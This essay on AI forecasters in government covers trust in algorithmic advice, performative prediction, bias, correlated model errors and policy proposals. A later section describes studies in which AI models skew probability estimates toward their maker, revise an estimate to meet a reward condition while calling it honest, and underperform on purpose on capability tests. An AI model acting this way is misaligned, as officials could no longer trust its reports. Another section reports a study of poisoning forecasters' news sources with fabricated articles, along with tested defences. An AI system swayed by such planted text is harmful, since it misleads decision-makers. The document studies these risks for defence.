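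Policy experts may resist models for less considered reasons. Laura Gilbert, a former member of the data science team at 10 Downing Street, told a conference that policy experts had dismissed her models. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) reports her conclusion that experts often rely on their own confidence instead of measured accuracy. One modeller's complaint can't show how common this is, or whether the models were good. Controlled experiments are better evidence, because the researcher can give people the same advice and vary only where it appears to come from.

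### How people weigh advice from a machine

Psychologists have found that people sometimes trust machines too little and sometimes accept their advice surprisingly readily. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. People seem to forgive a human forecaster's errors more easily than a model's.

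Even a good forecaster often appears to be wrong. If a perfectly calibrated AI system gives 80% to each of ten independent events, the chance that at least one of them doesn't happen is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An official who stops trusting the system after its first miss will therefore very likely abandon a system that is working as it should.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency among people who had not seen the machine fail. They measured how far people moved towards advice:

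Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then received advice. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Suppose an official who responds the same way puts the chance of an event at 20% and then receives a forecast of 60%. The official would move to 38% if the forecast seemed to come from an algorithm and to 32% if it seemed to come from other people.

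Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave less weight to advice, including advice from an algorithm, and their answers were less accurate as a result. In this test, experience mostly made them stay too close to their first guess, though it also gives officials good reasons to question a machine. Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten that people will accept a precise figure such as 11% from an AI when they would dismiss it from a person. The experiment supports his prediction more for the public than for the officials an AI forecaster would advise.

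People can also trust machines too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good reasons not to. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to be slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew a lot. A short introductory course could therefore move officials from distrust to overreliance, though the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task.

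Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) that national security professionals who received forecasts in numbers instead of words were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. Intelligence agencies have long worried about the opposite effect, that exact probabilities make leaders overconfident. But professionals who had to estimate probabilities themselves did become more overconfident when they used numbers, and the weakest forecasters were affected most. These results favour giving officials numerical forecasts from a tested source over asking them to estimate the probabilities themselves.

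*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, by Vivalt and Coville, reports experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops in which policymakers responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. An official with the first bias who receives two equally reliable forecasts, one that a job-training scheme will work and one that it won't, will end up more optimistic than before. Better forecasts don't remove this bias, and if forecasts become cheap and very plentiful, it can distort officials' beliefs more often.

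### Does adding a person make the forecast better?

Many officials will want a person to review all AI advice. This review may be justified for accountability, but it improves accuracy only under certain conditions.

In the best-known experiment on people forecasting with machine help, *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. One version of the assistant followed the methods of superforecasters, and another was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group.

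Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. This is partly because one of the six questions drew extreme answers. Without that question, the good assistant's gain was 41% and the bad one's was 29%. The size of either gain is very uncertain, since removing one question widens the difference between them from almost nothing to 12 points. Schoenegger and colleagues also found no consistent sign that the assistants helped weaker forecasters more, or that they harmed the crowd's combined forecast by making everyone think alike.

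This comparison shows that a better AI improved people's forecasts. It doesn't show whether people improve the AI's forecasts, which is now the more important question because the best systems are roughly level with experts. A 2026 University of Michigan study of ventures found that adding people lowered accuracy.

Both results can be true, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose that an AI's forecasts typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points, an official's miss by 20, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. The avoidable part of the Brier score is the average squared miss, which is 0.01 for the AI and 0.04 for the official. If they simply split the difference, it becomes

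(0.01 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.0125

The official has done much better than before, but the AI alone would have done better still. Giving the AI 80% of the weight and the official 20% yields 0.8² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.008, which is lower than either. So a weaker forecaster's input can improve a stronger one's forecast, as long as the stronger one gets most of the weight.

In general, let *a* be the AI's typical miss, *h* the official's larger one and *r* the correlation between their errors. The official's forecast deserves some positive weight only if

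r < a/h

In the example, a/h is 0.5, so if the official has read the same news as the AI and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5 or more, averaging in the official's view can't help. An ambassador who has just spoken to the foreign minister may be worth including even if they're a worse forecaster overall, because the ambassador's errors come from different sources.

The experiments on advice suggest that people are unlikely to weight the two forecasts correctly on their own. In the example, an official who starts at 20% and sees an AI forecast of 60% should move to 52%. With the weight that Logg and colleagues measured for algorithms, the official would move only to 38%. An organisation can avoid this by recording the official's forecast before showing the AI's, then combining the two with a fixed formula based on past scores. After enough questions, it could also use that record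 to check whether the official's forecasts made the combined forecast more accurate than the AI's alone.

### Trust carried over from routine cases

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a 16-month project with a university's emergency-planning team, mainly with five officials. The researchers built a simulation in which a language model generates what each member of a crowd does and says, and they followed the officials closely as they learned to trust it. The simulation was meant to aid planning, not to produce probabilities, but the officials had to decide whether to believe it, as they would with a forecast.

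The first version simulated 100 students spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The officials thought the problem mattered but rejected the simulation because they could not compare it with real behaviour, as much of the real conversation would happen in private channels. The team therefore turned to the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year in a stadium where anyone can watch the crowd leave.

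The officials found a version with 3,000 simulated people convincing enough to use recordings of it to train volunteers. When the researchers watched the real ceremony in May 2025, they saw that more than half of those attending were family and friends, and that the worst congestion came from students looking for their relatives. The simulation had included no relatives, so the researchers added them, increased the crowd to about 13,000 and showed the officials the new version in June.

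This time the simulated crowd took about 20 minutes to leave, as the real one does. One official said the match gave the team "some baseline trust". The officials then used the simulation to explore severe storms and bomb threats, which nobody had observed. Li and colleagues call this process a trust bootstrap and recommend it for making such simulations useful.

In the storm scenario, evacuating 80% of people took 23% less time when an unused exit in the north-west corner was opened. Moving the volunteers made little difference. The officials sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review. They adopted two other changes: training volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones, and using different procedures for different kinds of emergency.

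The officials' trust is understandable, although a routine exit tests only part of the simulation. It shows whether the simulation is right about the effects of aisle width, crowd size and people's wish to find their families, but not about whether frightened people obey a volunteer, believe an announcement or run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency and didn't test whether the changes made anyone safer.

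Suppose that before the routine test, an official sees a 40% chance that the simulation is right about both routine exits and emergencies, a 30% chance that it is right only about routine exits, and a 30% chance that it is wrong about both. If passing the test rules out the last possibility, the chance that the simulation is right about emergencies rises to 0.4/0.7, or 57%. More routine tests won't raise it further, because a simulation that is right only about routine exits would pass them too. Yet an official who watches ten successes in a row will probably feel much more than 57% sure.

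The match was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because the researchers had redesigned the simulation after watching the May ceremony and then judged it partly by its resemblance to that ceremony. Tuning a forecaster on its test questions creates the same problem. Predicting the next year's ceremony would have been a harder test.

Some of the proposals also depend more than others on the untested part. Another exit helps largely because of the shape of the stadium, which is the same in a storm, while the value of new instructions for volunteers depends on how people react to them under threat. The officials were able to adopt the new instructions at once because they were cheap and within the officials' authority, and better-trained volunteers are unlikely to do harm. But if the proposal had been risky, such as keeping people in their seats during a bomb threat, the simulation's success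 with an ordinary crowd would have been a poor reason to adopt it.

Officials can make the same mistake with AI forecasters if they treat hundreds of good forecasts about elections and interest rates as proof that a system will do well on a question about the 2040s. Astral Codex Ten points out that researchers still need to learn how accuracy declines as questions become less ordinary.

### Overruling a forecast: the AI treaty

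The blogger Alexander has described receiving an unwelcome forecast. In the summer of 2026, Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and effort into such a treaty.

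Alexander rejected both numbers because the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved accurate, and because AI specialists, including many people in his movement, had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

The first reason is sound, but it doesn't justify rejecting the forecast entirely. A forecaster outside its tested range may be wrong in either direction, so the true chance could be lower than 1%. Doubting a forecast also doesn't justify returning to one's earlier estimate. Suppose Alexander had privately thought the chance was 10%, and considered that estimate and the AI's 1% equally likely to be right. The reasonable estimate would then be 5.5%, about half the original.

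The second reason applies only in part. The specialists' successful forecasts were mostly about how fast AI would improve. A treaty also requires two rival governments to negotiate, agree on inspections and ratify the result, and knowing about AI gives no obvious advantage in predicting whether they will. It does help predict how alarming AI will become, which matters because it affects how badly the governments will want a treaty. A specialist who expects much faster progress than the forecasters do has a specific reason to give a probability above 2.2%, and can say how far above.

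A low probability also wouldn't prove the campaign was a waste of money, because that depends on how much the campaign changes the chance of a treaty. If $20 million raised the chance from 1% to 1.5%, the spending would be worthwhile for anyone who valued the treaty at more than $4 billion. Alexander could have accepted the forecast and kept funding the work.

Alexander admits that it looks bad to complain that other people will ignore AI forecasters and then to reject them "the first time they really challenge my worldview". The objection is weak mainly because Alexander decided that the question was out of range only after seeing the 1% forecast, and might well not have objected to 40%. An official who would have quoted the 40% to a minister should also take the 1% seriously. Officials can guard against this inconsistency by writing down, before asking, how much weight the system deserves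 on that kind of question.

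## Forecasts that change events, and forecasters that can be biased or manipulated

If Alexander's movement had believed the 1% forecast for an AI treaty and stopped funding the campaign, the forecast itself would have made a treaty less likely. Most forecasting tests rest on the assumption that forecasts don't affect the events they predict. Officials may also assume that an AI forecaster reports its best estimate and that nobody has tampered with its evidence. All three assumptions become less safe as more people rely on AI forecasts.

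### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Such a prediction can be self-fulfilling, like a rumour that petrol stations will run dry, or self-defeating, like a forecast of traffic jams that persuades drivers to stay at home.

Suppose an AI forecaster publishes the probability *p* of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Depositors read the forecast and react to it, so the true chance of a run becomes a function of the forecast, g(*p*). A fixed point is a forecast that is correct once people have read it, so that g(*p*) = *p*. There can be more than one fixed point. For example, most depositors might stay calm after a forecast of 30%, making the chance of a run 30%, but panic after a forecast of 98%, making the chance 98%.

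Either forecast would be honest and well calibrated, but they don't score equally well. The expected Brier score (lower is better) is

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p))

The first term is zero at a fixed point. The second is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the calm forecast and 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, for the alarming one. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy therefore does better by giving the alarming forecast, even though the bank would probably have survived if it had given the calm one. The forecaster's track record wouldn't reveal the damage. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish from the truth.

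The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work relies on it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after it has been made, and they find that the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point, even when only one exists.

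For example, suppose the chance of a run on another bank is 20% plus half of the published forecast. The only fixed point is 40%, which has an expected score of 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster says 0% instead, the chance of a run falls to 20% and the expected score improves to 0.20, but a depositor who believes the forecast expects no risk and faces a 20% one. A small step away from the fixed point adds almost nothing to the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, but can make the outcome noticeably more predictable. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

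Current training methods mostly avoid rewarding a model for influencing the events it forecasts. When builders train a model on questions that have already been resolved, its forecasts come too late to affect the outcomes, so it can't improve its score that way. The incentive would appear if a company kept retraining a widely read forecaster on how its own published forecasts turned out.

### Remedies and what they cost

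One remedy is to change the scoring rule. For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as anyone wants. However, the rule makes accuracy count far more at some probabilities than at others. In the second bank example, keeping the error within one percentage point would make accuracy near 67% count about 65 times as much as accuracy near 50%. The method can't work in general for questions with three or more outcomes. It also leaves the forecaster preferring either the highest or the lowest fixed point, which could still be the bank run.

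Another approach is to adjust each forecast to match the result of the previous one, without rewarding the forecaster for making events more predictable. In the second bank example, a forecast of 0% leads to a 20% risk, so the next forecast is 20%. That forecast leads to a 30% risk, the next leads to 35%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 40%. When there are several fixed points, the first forecast determines where the process ends, so an alarming one could still lead to 98%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that in some settings such methods settle on the worst available prediction.

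Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. On a small, random share of occasions, their counterfactual oracle's answer stays hidden, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, so it can't gain anything by influencing them.

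The drawback is that the counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When investors read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a forecast of 6 that would have been correct if unread led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

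The oracle also learns only from hidden answers. If the system hides 5% of them, the oracle needs 20 questions for each one it can learn from. Officials get no forecast when an answer is hidden, even if it would have warned of an attack. They can't consult a second oracle, because its answer would influence events and spoil the first oracle's test.

For warnings, though, officials often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast, because that shows how bad things would be if nobody responded. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that lead people to prevent what was predicted.

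### When a warning prevents the event

Suppose a cholera outbreak is 80% likely unless the health ministry treats the water supply, which would cut the risk to 10%. The ministry will act on any forecast above 50%. If the forecaster says 80%, the ministry acts, there is probably no outbreak, and the expected Brier score is a poor 0.58. If the forecaster says 10%, the ministry does nothing and the risk stays at 80%. No published forecast can be correct, because the risk is 10% after any forecast above 50% and 80% after any other. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 50%, which prompts no action and leaves an outbreak 80% likely.

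A track record that counts each prevented outbreak as an error penalises the most useful warnings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a doctor who uses a timely prediction of illness to prevent it, and notes that acting on predictions can make a model's measured performance worse.

The forecaster can avoid this by giving two causal forecasts, 80% if the ministry does nothing and 10% if it treats the water. The evaluator scores only the one whose condition came true. If the ministry treats the water and no outbreak follows, the 10% forecast gets a good score of 0.01. The 80% forecast can't be scored, so the evaluator has to judge forecasts like it from other cases, such as districts where treatment came too late. It also helps to forecast earlier steps, such as whether inspectors will find the bacteria in the water this week.

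If the forecaster gave only one number, the evaluator should leave out every question on which officials acted because of the forecast, whether or not the event happened. Leaving out only the false alarms would make the forecaster look more accurate than it was. Officials should also record their response at the time. Otherwise, a vendor could excuse any mistake by deciding afterwards which warnings officials had heeded.

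### Political and national slant

AI forecasters can also be consistently wrong in one direction because of the information they are given. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 65 Polymarket questions about who would control towns in Ukraine. Three models predicted how the market price would move. Given little more than the question and the current price, they overestimated the chance of Russian gains by an average of 2.0 percentage points relative to later prices. Adding English-language news, a war map and traders' comments raised this to 3.4 points. The market also overestimated Russian gains, by 3.5 points compared with what happened, so the models' error relative to actual outcomes was probably larger.

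When the English material shifted a forecast towards capture, the shift was in the wrong direction 64–72% of the time. The same was true of a fourth model that had already learned the outcomes in training, which suggests that the slant came mainly from the articles. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the slant in the other three models, but the gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant and forecasts about diplomacy got worse. The slant accounted for only 2–9% of the models' total error. A defence ministry would still be wise to include local-language sources, since small errors in the same direction add up across many decisions.

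There is also evidence of party-political bias. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined daily predictions from nine model set-ups during the 2024 US election. All nine overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris, and the median prediction was 10–15 points above the polls. Web access didn't reliably help. Errors about Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. These were old models answering a simple prompt, so the result may not apply to a current forecasting system.

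Political bias is harder to show in forecasts of what a government would achieve. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, GPT-4o and Grok predicted higher incomes, less poverty and cleaner air under Harris than under Trump. The predicted difference in GDP per person was $388 for GPT-4o and $802 for Grok. These forecasts could reflect political bias or a reasonable reading of the two candidates' policies, and nobody can check which because Harris did not become president.

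The language of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that switching from English to Chinese shifted all 11 models' positions on China's claims in the South China Sea in the same direction. Both papers measured opinions rather than probabilities, but their results suggest that officials could check a forecasting system by asking it the same question in two languages and looking into any large difference.

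Bias can also be deliberate. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that governments will require some AI systems to be biased, so that different countries' systems give different forecasts.

### Why agreement between AIs is weak evidence

An official who worries about one system's bias may consult several, but this helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose a coup has a 10% chance, and an AI system raises the alarm before 80% of coups but also in 20% of quiet periods. One alarm raises the probability of a coup to 31%. If three systems like this made unrelated mistakes, three alarms would raise it to 88%. If all three use the same model and the same articles, they will nearly always give the same answer, and the probability should stay close to 31%.

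Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro described them as a single oracle with some noise. That figure overstates the models' similarity, because Spiro measured every model's error against the same yes/no outcome. If two forecasters each missed the true probability of a coin toss by about 20 points, in unrelated directions, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86 by this measure. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is more worrying because averaging their forecasts can't correct it.

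Studies of other tasks also find shared mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme cases. In one of the tests, averaging the models didn't reduce their bias at all, whereas it would have cut the bias by a factor of nearly four if their biases had been independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

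Better models may not solve this. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Someone with different evidence, such as the ambassador in the earlier example, would give a more independent second opinion.

Shared mistakes would do more harm if human forecasters copied them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, and found no significant influence on the crowd's forecasts. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured, and Metaculus users are probably less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

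### Planted news and thin markets

Most AI forecasters search the open web, where anyone can publish. A government that wanted a rival to underestimate the risk of an invasion could plant reassuring stories for the rival's forecasting system to find, without needing access to the system.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added fabricated articles to an archive of 17.4 million news articles and ran three forecasters, built on small open models, on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions. With five fabricated articles per question, the best forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. One forecast of the probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%. An article had the same effect whether its label named a major news agency or an obscure website.

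Lu and Zhang also measured three defences. The table shows how often fabricated articles pushed a forecast from below 50% to above it. Just rerunning the forecaster did this about 12% of the time.

| Defence | Easier attack | Harder attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% (one article) | 74% (five articles) |
| Accept only well-known publishers | 14% (unknown publishers) | 77% (faked publisher names) |
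| Forecast from each article separately and take the median | 18% (one article) | 52% (five articles) |
| Remove text that looks machine-written | Filter removed every article | 67% (articles written to evade the filter) |

Taking the median protects the forecast as long as most of the articles are genuine. One false article among seven can't move it far, but five can. Using the median also improved the forecasts when there was no attack, so builders have little reason not to use it. A list of trusted publishers works only if the system can verify where an article came from, for example by taking it directly from a news agency's feed. Filtering more strictly for relevance backfired. The fabricated articles had been written to fit the question, so the filter removed more genuine articles than fabricated ones.

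These forecasters were much weaker than the leading systems. Even without an attack, the best one did worse than always forecasting the base rate of 15%, which scored 0.127. A stronger model might detect that no other source confirmed Tether's collapse. The experiment shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against the systems a government is likely to buy.

Some AI forecasters use prediction market prices, so people can also manipulate a forecast by trading. Suppose buying $3,000 of contracts raises the price in a quiet market from 10 cents to 30, and an AI forecaster gives that price half of the weight in its forecast. The forecast rises by ten percentage points. If the true chance is still 10%, the manipulator paid an average of about 20 cents for contracts worth 10 cents and expects to lose about $1,500, which is very little for a government. Other traders can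 profit by correcting the price, but this may take days if there are few of them. Officials can reduce the risk by ignoring markets with little trading and by asking for a second forecast made without the market price.

Lu and Zhang recommend that forecasting systems look for independent confirmation and report more uncertainty when sources conflict. An agency can also have a person read the evidence whenever a forecast moves sharply. If five new articles have raised the estimated risk from 15% to 95%, it is well worth having an analyst spend a morning checking them.

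### Could an AI shade its own forecasts?

A capable AI might also misstate a probability to influence how people act on it. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's remark that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. He is uneasy about powerful companies controlling highly accurate forecasters. A further worry is that the AI could have preferences of its own.

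The best evidence that models' preferences affect their estimates comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They had a user ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mention a possible investment in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its maker, Google.

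In another test, the user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its estimate repeatedly until it reached 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the answer as honest, which would have falsely reassured an official who read it.

This doesn't show that the models were carrying out a plan. Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from their behaviour, many of the effects were small, and none of the tests involved a high-stakes decision. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, which biases comparisons with other companies' models against Claude.

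*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) found more open behaviour in a game where models advised another player and benefited if that player believed a number was higher than it was. In the plain versions of the game, most models reported the true number plus almost exactly the amount by which they gained from exaggerating, although in theory such an adviser should be vague. Anyone who knew their incentive could subtract it and recover the truth, but officials would rarely know an AI forecaster's incentive so precisely.

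Models can also conceal their abilities. *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers prompted or trained models to do badly on selected tests of dangerous abilities, and concludes that models can misreport. None of these studies caught an AI forecaster misstating a probability to change a government's decision, but such a case would be hard to catch. As in the flood example, moving a forecast from 11% to 9% can change a decision while barely affecting the Brier score. A system could also report its actual estimates on a thousand questions with known answers and misstate its estimate only on the question that affects a decision.

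Officials can do what Betley and colleagues did and ask the same question twice, changing only the interested party. If a forecast about AI regulation depends on which company would benefit, they shouldn't rely on it. This test won't reveal a preference that affects both versions equally, so a ministry regulating AI companies should also get forecasts from people, or from models made by firms with different interests.

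### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build an AI, called Scientist AI, that has no preferences about what happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out the idea, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops it further. The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true.

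Two features are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, its training data separates facts from claims. If a minister writes that a bank is safe, the data records that the minister wrote this, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the bank is safe. It should therefore be less likely to imitate the minister's motives. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its forecasts. Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, withholds forecasts that seem likely to cause harm.

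Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway:

Chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the training data equally well, and C is the factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. To take invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof shows that the risk is small if C × R is small, but Bengio and colleagues only argue, and do not prove, that C × R would be small. They expect R to be tiny because causing a disaster on purpose would take many coordinated false answers, which are unlikely to arise by chance.

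That argument is weaker for small distortions that could mislead a ministry, since moving one forecast from 11% to 9% takes no coordination. The design is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but don't give a complete method for doing it. Their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, human misuse or hostile inputs. Recording who made each claim might help against planted news, which fooled forecasters that ignored their sources, but nobody has tested this. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system with independent checks.

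The proposal deals with self-fulfilling forecasts by having the Predictor estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. For the first bank, it would report that either forecast, 30% or 98%, would come true if published. The surrounding code would then choose between them by a rule that people had written and could audit. This removes the AI's incentive to announce the run, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the rule. A government could use it to prevent panics, or to publish whichever self-fulfilling forecast suited it best.

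## Proposals for using AI forecasters in government

Gilbert (2026) argues in *How AI can transform policymaking* that many policies fail because nobody asks the questions that would expose their flaws. One example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion British reform of probation, the supervision of offenders in the community. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and paid them by results, without a pilot. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive and can't be attributed to one company, so the ministry was paying for something it couldn't properly measure. It had predicted £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

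The ministry had its own forecast, but it had none from anyone without a stake in the reform, and no early sign of whether its own was going wrong. An AI forecaster could have cheaply supplied an independent forecast, and forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether the companies would hire enough staff, might have provided the early sign. But the ministry went ahead despite objections from probation staff, and it might have done the same despite a warning from an AI forecaster.

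### The main proposals

When the Center for AI Safety announced its forecasting bot FiveThirtyNine in 2024, it also argued for using such bots in policymaking. It said that senior officials can't absorb all the information on a complicated topic or tell which sources to trust. A bot that answers in seconds, far more cheaply than a prediction market, could give them an impartial probability and act as a neutral third party between interest groups. It could also estimate the probability of risks that experts notice before the public does, such as China stealing OpenAI's models. This argument depends on the bot being accurate and neutral. Critics soon disputed its accuracy, and the test didn't measure neutrality. The Center warned of overreliance, neglected tail risks and self-fulfilling forecasts, and admitted that the bot would give a probability even for an invalid question.

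Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that better tools alone won't be enough, because political and selfish motives already distort what people believe. Finnveden suggests a truly non-partisan government agency that would either use AI to inform decisions or openly review how other parts of government use it. One reason to set it up early is that people are more willing to back a new method before they know what it will conclude, since they tend to expect it to support their views. Once the method's forecasts contradict a party's platform, that party has a reason to oppose the agency. Even so, Finnveden leans towards improving the tools outside government first, because working with governments is slow.

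Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool such an agency might use. An official would type an ordinary question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system would write several precise versions of the question, forecast an answer to each, and explain how those answers might not address what the official meant to ask. This would automate much of the question-writing that took the researchers on the conditional-trees project so long.

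In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes forecasting as the "opinion layer" of AI. Companies train chatbots to avoid opinions on contested subjects because customers punish any hint of bias. But these are often the subjects on which careful thinking would help most. Alexander would certify the method of answering that predicts best on forecasting tests, then let AI systems apply it to contested questions. If a voter asked whom to support, the AI would describe what might happen under each candidate, such as a recession or a boom, and discuss which future is better, without naming a candidate to support.

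A certificate is evidence of accuracy only on the kinds of question in the test, which limits the otherwise attractive division between facts and values. ForecastBench mostly scores predictions about the next few months. Comparing the economy under two possible presidents takes two causal forecasts over four years, and at most one of them can be checked against what happens. A certified system could therefore favour one party on these questions without lowering its benchmark score.

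Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to concentrate on the options officials have. They argue that officials have neglected forecasts partly because knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't show whether a particular action would change that chance. They expect that senior officials will have to order the change, since forecasts are rarely used in planning otherwise. They write about forecasts of AGI, but the argument applies just as well to forecasts of strikes or droughts. Their proposal would rely on AI forecasters most for predicting the effects of policies, which is where the evidence for them is weakest.

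AI could also help to draft policy options. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a language model that plays several interested parties, criticises a draft policy from each one's perspective, keeps the changes that help and repeats. This produced a more detailed plan for reducing violent crime than a simple request did, though RAND considers such drafts fit only to start a discussion. If a ministry used the same model to draft a policy and then forecast its effects, the forecast would not be an independent check on the draft.

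### Existing rules for models

A government using AI forecasters might borrow from the official guidance that banks have long had on checking their models. Three US agencies replaced the well-known 2011 version in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three, summarises the new guidance, which covers how to build, test and monitor models, compare their outputs with outcomes, and validate products bought from vendors. All of this would suit an AI forecaster, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The agencies said they planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it is mainly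 relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), Britain's guidance for government analysts, covers AI. First published in 2015, it now has advice on "black box" models, whose workings nobody can easily inspect. For each piece of analysis, a commissioner asks for the work, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it and an approver signs it off. One person is accountable for each role, and the assurer must be independent of the analyst. A department that buys analysis from a company remains accountable for meeting these requirements. Departments should also publish a list of their most important models at least once a year. Analysts may need to report regularly on a model's "health", because its accuracy can decline as conditions change from those in its training data.

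An AI forecaster is hard to fit into this system because it will answer almost any question, whereas a department can check a model of pension costs against the one job it does. The Government Analysis Function warns that models with many users are more likely to be used for purposes they weren't designed for, and it says the amount of checking should match the consequences of a mistake. If a forecast costs $8, fully reviewing every answer would cost far more than the answers themselves. A sensible compromise would be to test the forecaster thoroughly on each broad type of question, then check individual forecasts closely only when an expensive decision depends on them.

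### Safeguards and what they cost

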